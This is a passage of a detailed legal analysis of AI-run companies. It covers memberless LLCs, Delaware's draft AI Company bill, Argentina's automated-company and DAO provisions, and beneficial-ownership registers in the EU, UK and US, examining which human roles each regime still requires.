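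LoPucki thinks reform would fail mainly because states compete to sell company charters. States earn money by forming companies, and in the mid-2000s Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue this way. If one state banned algorithmic control, founders could go to another, and existing companies could move. He concludes that governments would have to end this competition altogether.

The doctrine covers only a company's internal affairs, so another state can still tax the company, require a licence, or demand a named person before it may enter a regulated trade. That state could also pass a law aimed at memberless companies and let the courts decide whether the doctrine protects them. The existing state bans on AI personhood probably wouldn't restrict such companies, because those bans leave open whether software may run a company.

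The founder would find Germany harder. A GmbH can lose its only member, for instance by acquiring its own shares, and German scholars have argued about what happens then since Max Hachenburg published an article on it in 1915. Hachenburg thought the company could continue indefinitely. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One objection to a company without members is that it has no functioning body to make decisions, but Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could fill that role. Even under Hachenburg's view, a GmbH would still need a human managing director.

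### The people who remain

A zero-member LLC still needs a founder, but the founder can be an existing company, including one that software already controls. A human may therefore need to found only the first company in a family. In a line that LoPucki quotes, Bayern compares legal personhood to fire, in that anyone who has it can pass it on.

The tax number is a more awkward problem. The founder can truthfully be the IRS's responsible party at the start, but once the founder withdraws, there may be no human who fits the description. It is also unclear whom the company could name to a bank that asks for a control person. Bayern's argument concerns the statutes that create companies, and doesn't change what tax authorities and banks may demand.

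The company must also have a registered agent. If the agent is a firm that serves more than 50 companies, the Delaware Code requires a human officer, director or managing agent to be generally present at its Delaware office during business hours. No agent may do the job solely through a virtual office.

Finally, every Delaware LLC must give its registered agent the name of a natural person as its communications contact. This person can be an employee or a designated agent and need not be an owner or manager. Two LLCs that own each other would therefore still need a human contact, though the Code doesn't stop one person from serving as the contact for any number of companies. If an LLC has no current contact, its registered agent may resign, which puts the company's certificate of formation at risk.

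## What would the Delaware and Argentine bills still require of humans?

An owner who puts software in charge of an LLC relies on statutes whose drafters expected people to run the business. In 2026, lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina received proposals that would explicitly provide for companies run by software. Under the Delaware General Assembly's June 2 draft, the manager of an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) must be an AI agent. The *Ley General de Sociedades*, a draft companies law proposed in May by Argentina's executive branch (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional), would create an "automated company" with no employees.

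Both bills would still require a human, but in different roles. Delaware's bill would require one to receive legal papers and act for the owner. Under Argentina's, a human would remain legally responsible for running the company, however much the software does in practice.

### A company that must have an AI manager

The Delaware draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and pursues set goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". An AIC's owner designates an AI agent as its manager. If the company loses its manager, the owner has to run the business and designate another AI agent within 30 days. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for that long. Unlike an ordinary Delaware corporation, which can't have software as a director, an AIC couldn't have a human as its permanent manager.

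Much of liability law depends on what someone knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a program. Under the draft, a court would therefore presume that the AI agent and the AIC, but not the owner, know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. If the map seller were an AIC and sold charts with a known error, the buyer wouldn't have to prove what the program knew or intended. The agent must also document each action in a signed record.

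An AIC would need approval before it could start trading. The draft places these companies in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a business may get exemptions from some rules. A committee would decide on each application, normally within 30 days. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, each of whom could send a stand-in. The committee could waive a licensing requirement only if the agency that enforces it agreed. Each trial would have to finish within 24 months.

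The map seller would also have to give up most of its customers. A company in the trial may test its service only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and individuals don't count as entities. So the map seller could supply hotels and bookshops but not a tourist ordering through the website. The drafters may not have intended this, since the draft also requires AICs to give counterparties the Attorney General's contact details for consumer complaints.

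### The people who remain in Delaware

An AIC has exactly one owner, called its member. The member acts through a member representative, who must be an individual, which the draft defines as "a living human being". The registered agent must have the representative's name, postal address, email address and telephone number, and must be told of any change within five days. The agent forwards legal papers to both the representative and the company. If a claimant can't serve the agent, the Secretary of State accepts the papers instead and notifies the representative.

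Anyone who accepts this post irrevocably consents to the authority of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC's business, and that consent still applies after they leave. This makes the representative easy to summon, but doesn't make them liable for the company's debts. The draft doesn't require the representative to live in a particular place or have any expertise. One person could represent any number of AICs without understanding how any of the companies' AI agents work.

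The applicant must disclose to the committee any criminal convictions, civil judgments and regulatory proceedings involving itself or its key personnel, including the individual it names as its point of contact. A conviction doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The draft doesn't prevent the contact from also being the member representative, and a small business would presumably use one person for both.

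The draft also requires a human at the registered agent's office. Delaware already has this rule for large agents, and the draft extends it to every agent that serves an AIC. The agent must also serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, so an owner couldn't set up a small agency just to serve its own AI companies. But the person at the office works for the agent, may serve thousands of companies, and needn't know anything about the map seller's business.

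These rules would be stronger if someone checked that the people were real. The draft requires registered agents to follow any rules the Secretary of State makes on verifying the identities of their communications contacts and certain other individuals on their records. It leaves the method to the Secretary, so an agent might have to meet the representative, examine a passport or just keep a copy of one.

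### Who signs?

The founding member signs the certificate of formation and, with few exceptions, every later filing. Whoever signs affirms under penalty of perjury that the information is accurate. Anyone who loses money by relying on a false filing can claim damages from the signer, the member or the company, but only from those who knew it was false.

The draft doesn't expressly require the signer of a public filing to be human. The member may authorise an agent to sign, in which case the filing must affirm the agent's authority. An AI agent would already be signing records of its own actions, but it's unclear whether the member could also authorise it to sign public filings.

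An AI agent probably could not serve as the member's agent. The draft's definition of "person" includes an AI agent only where the word refers to the manager, and the manager is an agent of the AIC, not of its member. Some doubt remains because the draft uses "individual" in other places where it requires a human, but not here. Replacing "agent" with "individual" in that subsection would remove the doubt.

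### Does a human have to own an AIC?

During the sandbox trial, the map seller's founder couldn't own an AIC personally and would have to place another company between themselves and the AIC. The sandbox rules require an applicant to be an entity organised under Delaware law, and "entity" doesn't include an individual. A successful applicant must then become the AIC's sole member. These rules override the definition of a member, which lists "an individual" before several kinds of Delaware entity and would otherwise allow the founder to own the AIC directly.

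No clause requires anyone to trace ownership beyond that company. If Bayern is right that an LLC can exist without members, the chain of owners might never reach a human. The draft requires a human representative, but that person need not be an owner or work for one.

The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, presumably to stop AI-managed companies from creating more of them, but the wording covers only direct ownership. An AIC might own an ordinary Delaware LLC, which could apply to become the member of a second AIC. The first AIC's registered purpose would have to allow it to own the LLC, and the committee would have to approve the LLC's application.

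The committee could close the gap, because it can add eligibility requirements and demand any information it considers necessary, including the name of the ultimate human owner. But it doesn't have to ask, and the public couldn't check the answer because the draft exempts sandbox applications from disclosure as public records.

In other respects, the AIC is stricter than the LLC. Its certificate of formation must name the member, which an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate need not do. A sale of the company takes effect only after an amended certificate names the new owner. An AIC without a member dissolves, with no 90-day period to find another, and its operating agreement can't change that rule. If the member is a company that dissolves or goes bankrupt, it loses its membership automatically. A founder couldn't withdraw and leave the AIC running with no owner, although a company that owns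 it might have no human owner.

### Capital instead of a person to sue

The draft removes some of the owner's liability, and in return requires the company to hold money. An AIC must be "adequately capitalized", which means that it meets all of these conditions:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
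- Its cash, or assets that it can quickly turn into cash, at least equal that minimum.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose the minimum were $50,000 and the map seller had liabilities of $30,000, including possible refunds. It would need assets worth more than $80,000, with at least $50,000 in cash or close to it. It couldn't pay profits to its owner if the payment took it below either level.

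An owner who keeps the company at this level gets a liability shield. As with an ordinary LLC, the owner isn't liable for the company's debts merely because it owns the company. The draft also blocks claims under agency law, which can make someone liable for what their agent does on their behalf. If the company was adequately capitalised when it caused the harm, a customer couldn't argue that the AIC was just the owner's instrument. The shield fails if the owner used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law. It also fails if the owner allowed the AIC to do business outside its registered purpose and knew, or should have known, that the AIC was doing so.

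The exception for willful violations covers more than knowing violations, because the draft counts a violation as willful if the person "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. An owner who ignored repeated complaints about an unlawful pricing system might lose the shield even if they never approved the prices.

The capital rules may weaken the shield further. The owner must contribute more money whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors may enforce this duty. If a court awarded an injured customer $1 million, the map seller's liabilities would rise by that amount, and the owner might have to put in enough money to cover them. But another clause protects the owner from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide whether this clause protects owners from large claims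 or whether creditors can still get the money by enforcing the duty to contribute.

Even under the reading that favours creditors, they can pursue only the member, which must itself be an entity during the trial. An applicant must prove that it has adequate capital, but the continuing test applies to the AIC. If the member later ran out of money, its own limited liability would normally protect the people behind it.

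The draft also gives the member duties of loyalty and care towards the AIC. These are hard to enforce because only the member may sue in the company's name. While the company is trading, a member that breaches these duties is therefore the only party entitled to sue over the breach.

### Who can shut the agent down?

Under the Delaware bill, an applicant must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability" to terminate its AI agent when the test ends or the state suspends it. The application must describe the emergency measures available, and the committee must consider whether there is a sufficient plan to end the test. The Secretary of State or a designee may immediately suspend the test and order the AIC to dissolve if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the owner is breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents.

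The duty to be able to stop the agent is arguably the draft's most useful requirement, since it gives the owner a role beyond receiving letters. A member representative who couldn't stop the map seller's software would be of little help to a customer it was overcharging. But the duty rests on the applicant, which is an entity. The draft doesn't require a particular human to hold the controls or remain on call. It also sets no deadline for stopping the agent after an order and doesn't require a demonstration that the agent can be stopped. The owner could satisfy the wording with an automated shutdown system and a sworn statement that it works.

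### Argentina's company without employees

Article 14 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's draft covers any type of company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor "human resources" for its ordinary operation. The company must declare its automation in its founding statute and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. Because Article 14 creates no new type of company, the general rules on members and administrators still apply.

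An automated company can do without employees but needs at least one member, although press accounts have differed on whether it needs shareholders. Article 1 defines a company as one or more persons who undertake to make contributions to a business, share in its profits and bear its losses. If nobody undertakes to contribute, there is no company to which Article 14 could apply.

That member need not be human. Article 24 lets companies be members of other companies, and lets one single-member company own another. The founding document must record a human member's name, tax number and address. If the member is a company, Article 10 requires its registration and tax details, but, as in Delaware, the founding document need not identify a human at the top of the ownership chain.

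Article 6 lets the founders sign either a formal public document or a private one with a certified signature or an approved form of digital or electronic signature. An advanced electronic signature must have a unique link to the signer, reveal any later change to the document, and leave no doubt that it expresses the signer's will. A program can apply such a signature, but only a person can be a founder, so the will must be that of the founder or someone acting for it.

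Articles 20 and 21 deal with straw owners by banning hidden members, merely apparent members and people who lend their names, and by making all of them liable without limit for debts the company can't pay. Someone who agrees to appear as the map seller's owner for a small fee therefore takes a serious risk, but a creditor has to discover the arrangement to hold them liable. The articles are also harder to apply if only an AI system is behind the straw owner. The system couldn't be a hidden member because it isn't a person, although a court might still treat the human as someone who had lent their name.

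### The administrator stays

Article 88 puts one or more "human or legal persons" in charge of a company's administration. Under Article 92, a company that takes the post must appoint a single human to carry out the administrator's duties permanently, and it shares liability for what that human does. Software is neither a human nor a legal person, so it can't be an administrator. Under the draft, performing an administrator's duties never by itself implies an employment relationship, so an automated company can have a human administrator and still have no employees.

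If there is only one administrator and no supervisory body, the company must also appoint at least one substitute, who has no liability until they take over. A company that prefers a supervisory body can appoint a lawyer, an accountant or another qualified economic professional, or a firm made up of them. The smallest company would normally involve two people. The wording may allow just one, because companies can probably hold both posts, and Article 92 doesn't stop them from choosing the same human to act for each. That would defeat the purpose of having a substitute, since both posts would fall vacant if that person died.

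Article 102 lets administrators use AI to carry out operations or make decisions. Using AI doesn't reduce their liability, and they remain responsible for configuring the system and supervising its results. The Delaware draft doesn't assign this duty to configure and supervise to any human. If the map seller's software cheated its customers, its Argentine administrator couldn't mount a defense by saying that the software had made the decision.

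Administrators could argue that they had supervised the AI system properly. Article 101 makes them liable only for fault, not automatically, and contains its own version of the business judgment rule. Under Article 14, the company itself pays for damage caused by its AI systems, out of its own assets. But the draft lets members choose the amount of capital, and Article 14 sets no minimum and does not require insurance. A victim might therefore recover very little if the system was well supervised and the company has few assets.

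*Noticias del día* (2026), the June 9 issue of the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, identified the most delicate legal problem as attributing will, responsibility and proof to a business without human operators. Argentina's draft is fairly clear on responsibility but weaker on proof, because Articles 14 and 102 don't require the company to record what its AI system decided or why. A customer would have to show that the administrator had failed to supervise the system, perhaps without any log of its decisions. Delaware's draft handles proof better because it requires signed records of the agent's actions, and the owner must keep the test's records for at least two years after the test ends.

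### Could a founder opt out of having an administrator?

Bayern's case for an LLC without members relies on treating a statutory rule as a default that the founder can change. A similar argument could be made about many more rules in the Argentine draft. Article 2 makes the draft's rules defaults unless they are mandatory, even where the text doesn't label them as defaults. Courts must read mandatory rules narrowly and treat doubtful ones as defaults. Article 70 lets the members decide which governing bodies the company has and what powers they hold.

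Several provisions suggest that the map seller's founder could not write a statute that gives all administrative powers to its software and appoints no administrator. The founding statute must set out how the company organises its administration, and the company must register its administrators and publish their names. Article 102 keeps administrators liable when AI makes decisions, which would have little effect if the company could choose to have none. Their liability also protects outsiders, who never agreed to the founder's terms.

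A court would probably insist on an administrator, but the draft doesn't describe Article 88 as mandatory, and Article 2 bars the public registries from adopting rules that restrict what the law allows. A registrar who received a company statute with no administrator might have to refuse it on a contested reading of the law and defend the refusal on appeal. Legislators who want a human in this post could add a sentence requiring one.

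### Companies governed by blockchain rules

The government's bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), and Articles 258 to 265 would let them become companies. A DAO runs under rules written in code on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and its participants typically hold digital tokens that may carry votes.

The rules on humans are stricter here than for an automated company. Article 260 requires every administrator to be human, and the company must register their appointment and departure. The founding document must identify the promoter (the person who signs it and organises the company's formation). It must also explain how the code ensures that only members with verified identities can acquire or transfer tokens. The company dissolves if a change to the code removes or undermines this mechanism.

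An ordinary automated company may have another company as its administrator, but a DAO may not, even though the other company would have to appoint a human anyway. This is probably because the drafters distrust anonymous token holders more than AI. The difference gives a founder who wants less scrutiny a reason to choose an ordinary company and not use a blockchain.

### A bill built around human responsibility

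Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, introduced a rival proposal, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It would also recognise automated companies and DAOs, and register low-risk companies within 24 working hours. But every company would need at least one identifiable, responsible human with a legal address in Argentina.

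For an automated company, this person is a permanent compliance officer, who answers for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's obligations to tax authorities, workers and consumers. Unlike Delaware's member representative, the officer can't forward a summons and leave the matter to someone else.

The bill gives owners good reason to keep the post filled, even if no official would notice a vacancy. Once the post has been vacant for 30 days, the limit on liability stops applying to obligations that arose during the vacancy. The administrators and any members who agreed to or tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for those obligations. Appointing a new officer restores the protection, but only for later obligations. If the map seller's officer left on March 1 and nobody had replaced them by the end of the month, a supplier who went unpaid in March could pursue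 the owner personally.

All automated companies would have to keep records that let the authorities reconstruct important automated decisions, and larger or riskier ones would also have to insure against harm from their systems. Companies could voluntarily register their critical AI systems, which would create a presumption that the human officer had acted diligently.

The bill makes the officer answer for the software but doesn't expressly give them authority to inspect, change or stop it. Someone might accept the job for a fee and become liable for a system that only the owner controls. The voluntary register could make this worse, because a company could keep its entries up to date and so protect an officer who did no real supervision. Requiring the officer to have access to the controls would be a modest change that combines Pagano's responsible human with Delaware's ability to shut down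 the agent.

The bill's rules for one-owner companies also contradict each other. Article 29 lets either a human or a legal person form a simplified company as its sole owner, but Article 30 treats the sole owner as the responsible human. If the owner is another company, Article 30 can't work as written, although the general rule would still require a human somewhere in the structure.

### What the arguments are about

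Critics of Delaware's bill see no need for the AIC, and they have a point. An owner can already let software run an LLC without applying to a committee, setting aside capital or paying the AIC's $1,000 annual tax, so an owner who only wants an AI-run map shop has little reason to choose the new form.

Supporters of the AIC can reply that it would make such businesses visible. The company must have "AIC" or the full phrase in its name. Before dealing with anyone, it must disclose who owns it, that the trial is temporary and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. The state would learn from the trial's records and final report. Gervais and Nay argue that a legal form gives injured people a defendant. That argument is stronger for a company that must hold money than for one its founder can leave without any.

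But the form is voluntary, so owners with something to hide will probably avoid it. The likely applicants are businesses that want exemptions from licensing rules or protection from claims under agency law. This liability shield deserves more of the critics' attention than the AI manager does, because its effect on customers depends on a minimum capital requirement that the Secretary of State hasn't yet set. If the minimum is high, customers who are harmed may recover more than they would from an ordinary owner with no money. If it is low, they lose a possible claim against the owner and get little in return.

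The dispute in Argentina is more about how firmly the law should tie a person to an AI-run company than about whether AI should run companies. In her explanatory statement, Pagano accepts the government's view that the existing law, which dates from the 1970s, needs modernising, but she objects to weakening responsibility in the process. She sums up her aim as fast registration without "ghost companies". President Javier Milei's government can fairly answer that its own draft bans straw owners and keeps administrators liable. The draft's weakness is the broad freedom it gives to contract around the rules. Pagano would restrict that freedom by making the rules that protect outsiders mandatory.

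Some opposition to Argentina's bill concerns provincial powers rather than AI. The Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* calls on the province's national senators to defend those powers when they consider the bill, and singles out the articles on company registration. This opposition could still affect the human roles, since the provincial registries would record who the administrators are.

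### How far the bills have got

The Delaware text is a draft with no bill number and, according to Fasken, awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. It needs votes from three-fifths of all members in each house because it imposes a tax and fees. The programme would start within six months of enactment, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. Even if it passed in January, there would be few AICs for some years.

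Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on May 29, 2026, and the Corrientes resolution cites it as file PE-193/26 in the national Senate. The bill appears to follow the May draft closely. It has the same rules on signing and registering the founding document, under the same article numbers. The Senate may still change the bill, and changes to Articles 2 and 88 could affect whether a human administrator remains compulsory.

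The table compares the human roles in each type of company. None of the texts limits how many companies one representative, contact or compliance officer may serve.

| Role | Delaware AIC | Argentine automated company, government bill | Argentine DAO company, government bill | Automated company, Pagano's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One Delaware entity during the trial; no human required | One or more members, who may all be companies | Members with checked identities | One or more members, with the humans behind them identified |
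| Manager or administrator | An AI agent | A human, or a company that appoints one human | One or more humans | Administrators under existing company law |
| Substitute | None | Required for a sole administrator if there is no supervisory body | Not specified in the DAO rules | Compliance officer must be replaced within 30 days |
| Human whom authorities can contact | Member representative and point of contact, possibly the same person | Administrator | Administrator | Compliance officer with a legal address in Argentina |
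| Human at an outside firm | One at the registered agent's office | None | None | None |
| Human responsible for supervising the AI | None named | Administrator | Administrator | Compliance officer |
| Fewest humans | 2 in practice | 2 in practice, possibly 1 on the wording | At least 1 | At least 1 |

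## Must a company name the human who owns it?

The Delaware and Argentine bills both allow a chain of owners that never reaches a human. Beneficial-ownership registers exist to identify a company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, directly or through other entities. The company normally has to identify that person and report the name.

Much of the pressure to collect these names comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Since 2022 its standard has required countries to give their authorities adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on companies' true owners. According to FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership of Legal Persons* (2023), a country may keep a register or use an equally efficient mechanism. In FATF's country reviews, countries that combined several sources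 of information prevented misuse better than those that relied on one.

### Tracing a share to a person

A large company may have thousands of shareholders, so the law sets a threshold for listing them on the register. The European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024, which applies from July 10, 2027, sets it at 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interest. The UK's Companies Act 2006 calls the equivalent owner a person with significant control (PSC) and requires more than 25%. If four friends each owned exactly a quarter of the map seller, an EU register would list all of them, but their shares alone would not put any of them on the UK register.

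When someone owns shares through other companies, the EU regulation multiplies the percentages down each chain and adds the results. Suppose the map seller is an EU company with two large shareholders, Atlas (45%) and Compass (40%). Ana owns 40% of Atlas and 30% of Compass.

- Through Atlas, she owns 40% × 45% = 18% of the map seller.
- Through Compass, she owns 30% × 40% = 12%.
- Together, she owns 30%.

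Neither chain reaches 25% by itself, but the total does, so Ana is a beneficial owner.

Multiplying ownership percentages can understate the power of someone who controls a company in the middle. Suppose instead that Ben owns 51% of a company that owns 40% of the map seller. Multiplying gives him 20.4%, but he can outvote the middle company's other owners and so decide how it votes its whole 40%. The regulation makes him a beneficial owner too.

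The UK's Companies Act counts an indirect holding only if the person has a majority stake at every step down to the company that holds the shares, rather than multiplying the percentages along the chain. Ben would count, with the full 40%, but Ana would not, because she has a majority of neither Atlas nor Compass. If Ben's company is a UK company with its own entry, the map seller lists that company, and anyone looking for Ben has to open that company's entry.

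Both systems also cover people who control a company by other means. Under the EU regulation, these means include the right to appoint or remove most of the board, certain veto rights, and the power to decide how the company distributes its profits. Control can also come from an informal agreement, a family relationship or a nominee. The UK has a broader test of "significant influence or control".

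For an AI-run business, these tests may matter more than the share threshold. The EU regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions within the company. An engineer who owns no shares but can rewrite the map seller's software, and so change its prices and payments, arguably has that possibility. But the regulation doesn't mention software, and a supplier that has the technical ability to install an update but no right to redirect the business would be a harder case.

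The 25% threshold may also fall. By July 2029, the European Commission must assess whether riskier categories of company need a lower one, normally no higher than 15%. More owners would then have to be named, but a company could still have no shareholder above the threshold. Five equal shareholders each hold 20%, and seven each hold about 14%.

### When nobody meets the test

FATF's Recommendation 10, which governs customer checks by banks, sets out three steps for identifying the person behind a company. The bank looks first for a person with a controlling share, then for someone who controls the company by other means. If it finds neither, it identifies the senior manager. The bank will therefore have a name as long as the company has a human manager, but that manager may be an employee who owns none of the company and takes orders from someone else.

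The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against financial secrecy, addresses this problem in its *Glossary Proposals to reform Recommendation 25* (2022). Its wording would record the manager as holding a management position, without changing the definition of a beneficial owner. The group also suggests tracing at least the 20 main shareholders or controllers to natural persons.

The EU is making a similar distinction. Its 2015 directive treated the senior manager as the beneficial owner if the company could find nobody else. Under the new regulation, the company must exhaust all possible means of identification and keep a record of its search. It then has to provide:

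- a statement that it has no beneficial owner or could not determine who the owner is, with reasons
- the details of every senior managing official, including date of birth, home address and the number of an identity document

A companion European Union directive (2024) puts both in the national register. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation on formats for submitting beneficial ownership information* (November 2025) would also require companies to supply either a chart of their ownership structure or proof that their ownership is dispersed.

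The UK requires less. A company that finds no registrable person tells Companies House that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that it has none, and it doesn't name a manager instead.

The two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to, because the UK register also lists the company's directors, at least one of whom must be human. Neither approach presents an employee as an owner. But the EU's demand for reasons is an advantage, because an official can test an explanation more easily than a bare statement, and a company that lies about having no owner must also invent a failed search.

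### How the UK checks identities

Until November 2025, someone could become a director or registered owner of a UK company without proving their identity to Companies House. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) sets out the rules that have applied since November 18, 2025. Nobody can form a company until its directors have verified their identities, and new owners must verify theirs within 14 days. Existing directors had to verify theirs with their company's next confirmation statement, during a transition year that ended on November 17, 2026.

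Most people can verify their identity for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in service. Companies House's *Making identity verification simple, secure and trusted* (2025) describes three routes: using a phone app, answering security questions online, or entering details from photo ID online and then visiting a Post Office. The app takes under two and a half minutes on average. Companies House accepts a biometric passport from any country for online verification, so an owner needn't be British. An authorised agent, such as an accountant, can also do the check and may charge for it.

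Directors and owners must then give their personal code, with a verification statement, for each company role they hold. One short check can therefore support any number of companies, and the arrangement depends on how well that check detects a forged face or document. Companies House also tells people they may need to share the code with someone they trust to file for them. A director could presumably give it to the map seller's software, which could prepare and submit the yearly statement with little further help.

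Compliance rose late in the transition year. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that by the end of June only 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had told Companies House that their identity was verified. *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (ABC Money, 2026) reports that by November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their confirmation statement. Another 11.4% were on what the registrar calls a compliance or enforcement pathway.

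The figures for individual roles are slightly lower. Companies House had counted 12.18 million verified appointments, or 85.55% of those due, which leaves about two million overdue. Someone who directs ten companies counts ten times, so the number of people is much smaller. The government's *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register* put it at nearly four million in June.

The law firm DLA Piper's guide *Identity verification and other company law aspects* (2025) lists corporate directors and the officers of corporate PSCs among those who don't have to verify their identity yet. If another company is the map seller's registered owner, nobody has to verify on that owner's behalf yet, although the map seller's own human directors must. People who file documents for companies will also have to verify, but not before November 2027, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated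 ECCTA Transition Plan*. This requirement may affect AI-run businesses more than most, because it would put an identified human behind filings that software can otherwise make.

### What happens to people who don't verify

The first convictions came on September 16, 2026, when a London court fined three directors. One had to pay £515 over his unverified colleague. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that the colleague took part in board decisions and signed the accounts, and verified her identity only about nine months after her deadline. The court fined her £166, plus costs and a surcharge, for acting while unverified and for the company's late confirmation statement.

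A company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities, and Companies House can also penalise the failure to file. ABC Money reports that an unverified identity made the offence more serious in 131 convictions for failing to file. The fines in those cases totalled £32,745, an average of £250 each.

Owners have faced less risk of enforcement. When the law firm Brodies published *First Prosecutions For Failure To Complete ID Verification* (2026) in early November, it knew of no publicised action against a person with significant control (PSC). If a PSC fails to verify their identity, only the PSC commits an offence, not the company or its directors. A director's failure to verify does not invalidate anything the director or the company has done.

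These rules give a reluctant owner little reason to come forward. The UK could prosecute someone who is easy to find and hasn't verified their identity, but the threat is weakest against an owner who doesn't exist or can't be traced. The map seller's contracts would still bind it and its customers. Companies House also plans to add a note to the register when someone misses a deadline. This may work better, since banks and suppliers could respond to the notes without waiting for a prosecution. Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* says the registrar has not given a start date for the notes.

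### The US register without US companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to give the US government a central record of company owners. It required most small companies to report any individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The reports went to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, and were not public. Under FinCEN's original rules, a senior officer counted as having substantial control, so even a company with no large owner would normally have had someone to report.

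Beneficial ownership reporting began in January 2024, but an interim rule in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the US. On August 11, 2026, Treasury announced that it was making the exemption permanent. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that FinCEN will delete the information it already holds about US persons. The final rule took effect on August 14, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues.

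Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* explains that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report their beneficial owners. Even these companies don't have to report owners who are US persons.

The map seller is a Delaware LLC, so it reports nobody to FinCEN. This would be true even if its owner lived abroad, because the exemption depends on where the company was formed. However, a foreign owner who registers an existing foreign company in Delaware may have to report.

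Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the rule gives relief to millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security. It does reduce paperwork, and most small companies have nothing to hide. But the exemption depends on where a company is formed, which the owner can choose, so it is a poor way to separate harmless companies from risky ones.

The exemption may not last. *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, a post by the law firm Sidley, reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in a federal court in Oregon on October 27, 2026. They argue that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the Act by exempting nearly all the companies Congress wanted to cover, and that deleting the records would break federal recordkeeping rules. The Act lets Treasury add exemptions under certain conditions, so the case may depend on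 how broad that power is. If FinCEN deletes the data and the states later win, companies would have to report it again.

### Who can look up an owner in Europe

Anyone can search the UK register for free, so the map seller's customers could find its registered owner. A 2018 EU directive also opened national registers to the general public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. The court held that public access seriously interfered with owners' rights to privacy and data protection and went further than was strictly necessary to fight money laundering.

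Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public soon afterwards. The 2024 directive instead gives access to authorities, to businesses that must check their customers, and to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering.

The court's concern was reasonable because a register that shows where an owner lives or how much they own can help a stalker or a blackmailer. But restricting access also leaves fewer people who might notice a false entry. A supplier who wonders whether the map seller's owner is real could check the register in London but might have to justify the request in Luxembourg.

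### How accurate are the entries?

The UK has published the most evidence, which suggests that many register entries were wrong. Companies House says identity verification led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control (PSCs). It has also removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024, which protects people whose addresses someone else had used. According to ABC Money, Companies House took over 138,000 actions against abuse between April and October 2026, affecting 73,000 companies and other bodies. It also prevented more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company.

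These numbers come from the registrar and measure its activity. A rise in corrections could mean that the register is getting cleaner or that staff are finding more of a large stock of errors, and none of the figures shows how many false entries remain. The government's estimate that full verification would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year doesn't show this either, because it measures the value of transparency, not the accuracy of the entries. An audit could estimate the number of false entries by taking a random sample of companies, tracing their owners independently and comparing the results with the register.

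Identity verification also can't prove ownership. It can show that the person named as the map seller's owner exists and holds a genuine passport, but a nominee or front director could pass the same check. To expose them, someone has to find the agreement behind the entry or trace the profits.

The EU regulation requires companies to check their ownership information at least once a year and report changes within 28 days. Owners must supply the information the company needs. Most companies must also convert or immobilise bearer shares, which have long been used to hide ownership because they belong to whoever physically holds the certificate. Owners who do not comply will lose their voting rights in July 2029, and the company will have to cancel their shares a year later. This will help with paper certificates, but the register will still depend heavily on what companies report about themselves.

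### Software in charge, or no owner at all

None of these registers records whether a human or a program makes the company's decisions. If the map seller were a UK or EU company with a single owner, its entry would not change when software took over the work. The owner's name would still be useful, since that person could probably replace the software and would receive the profits.

A founder who gives up control is harder to classify. The 1,000 powerless members of Bayern's LLC might each hold about 0.1%, so nobody would come close to the threshold. The founder who pays 20 of them to vote no might still count as a controller under the EU regulation, which recognises informal agreements and voting arrangements as possible means of control. But it isn't clear that blocking every change amounts to imposing decisions.

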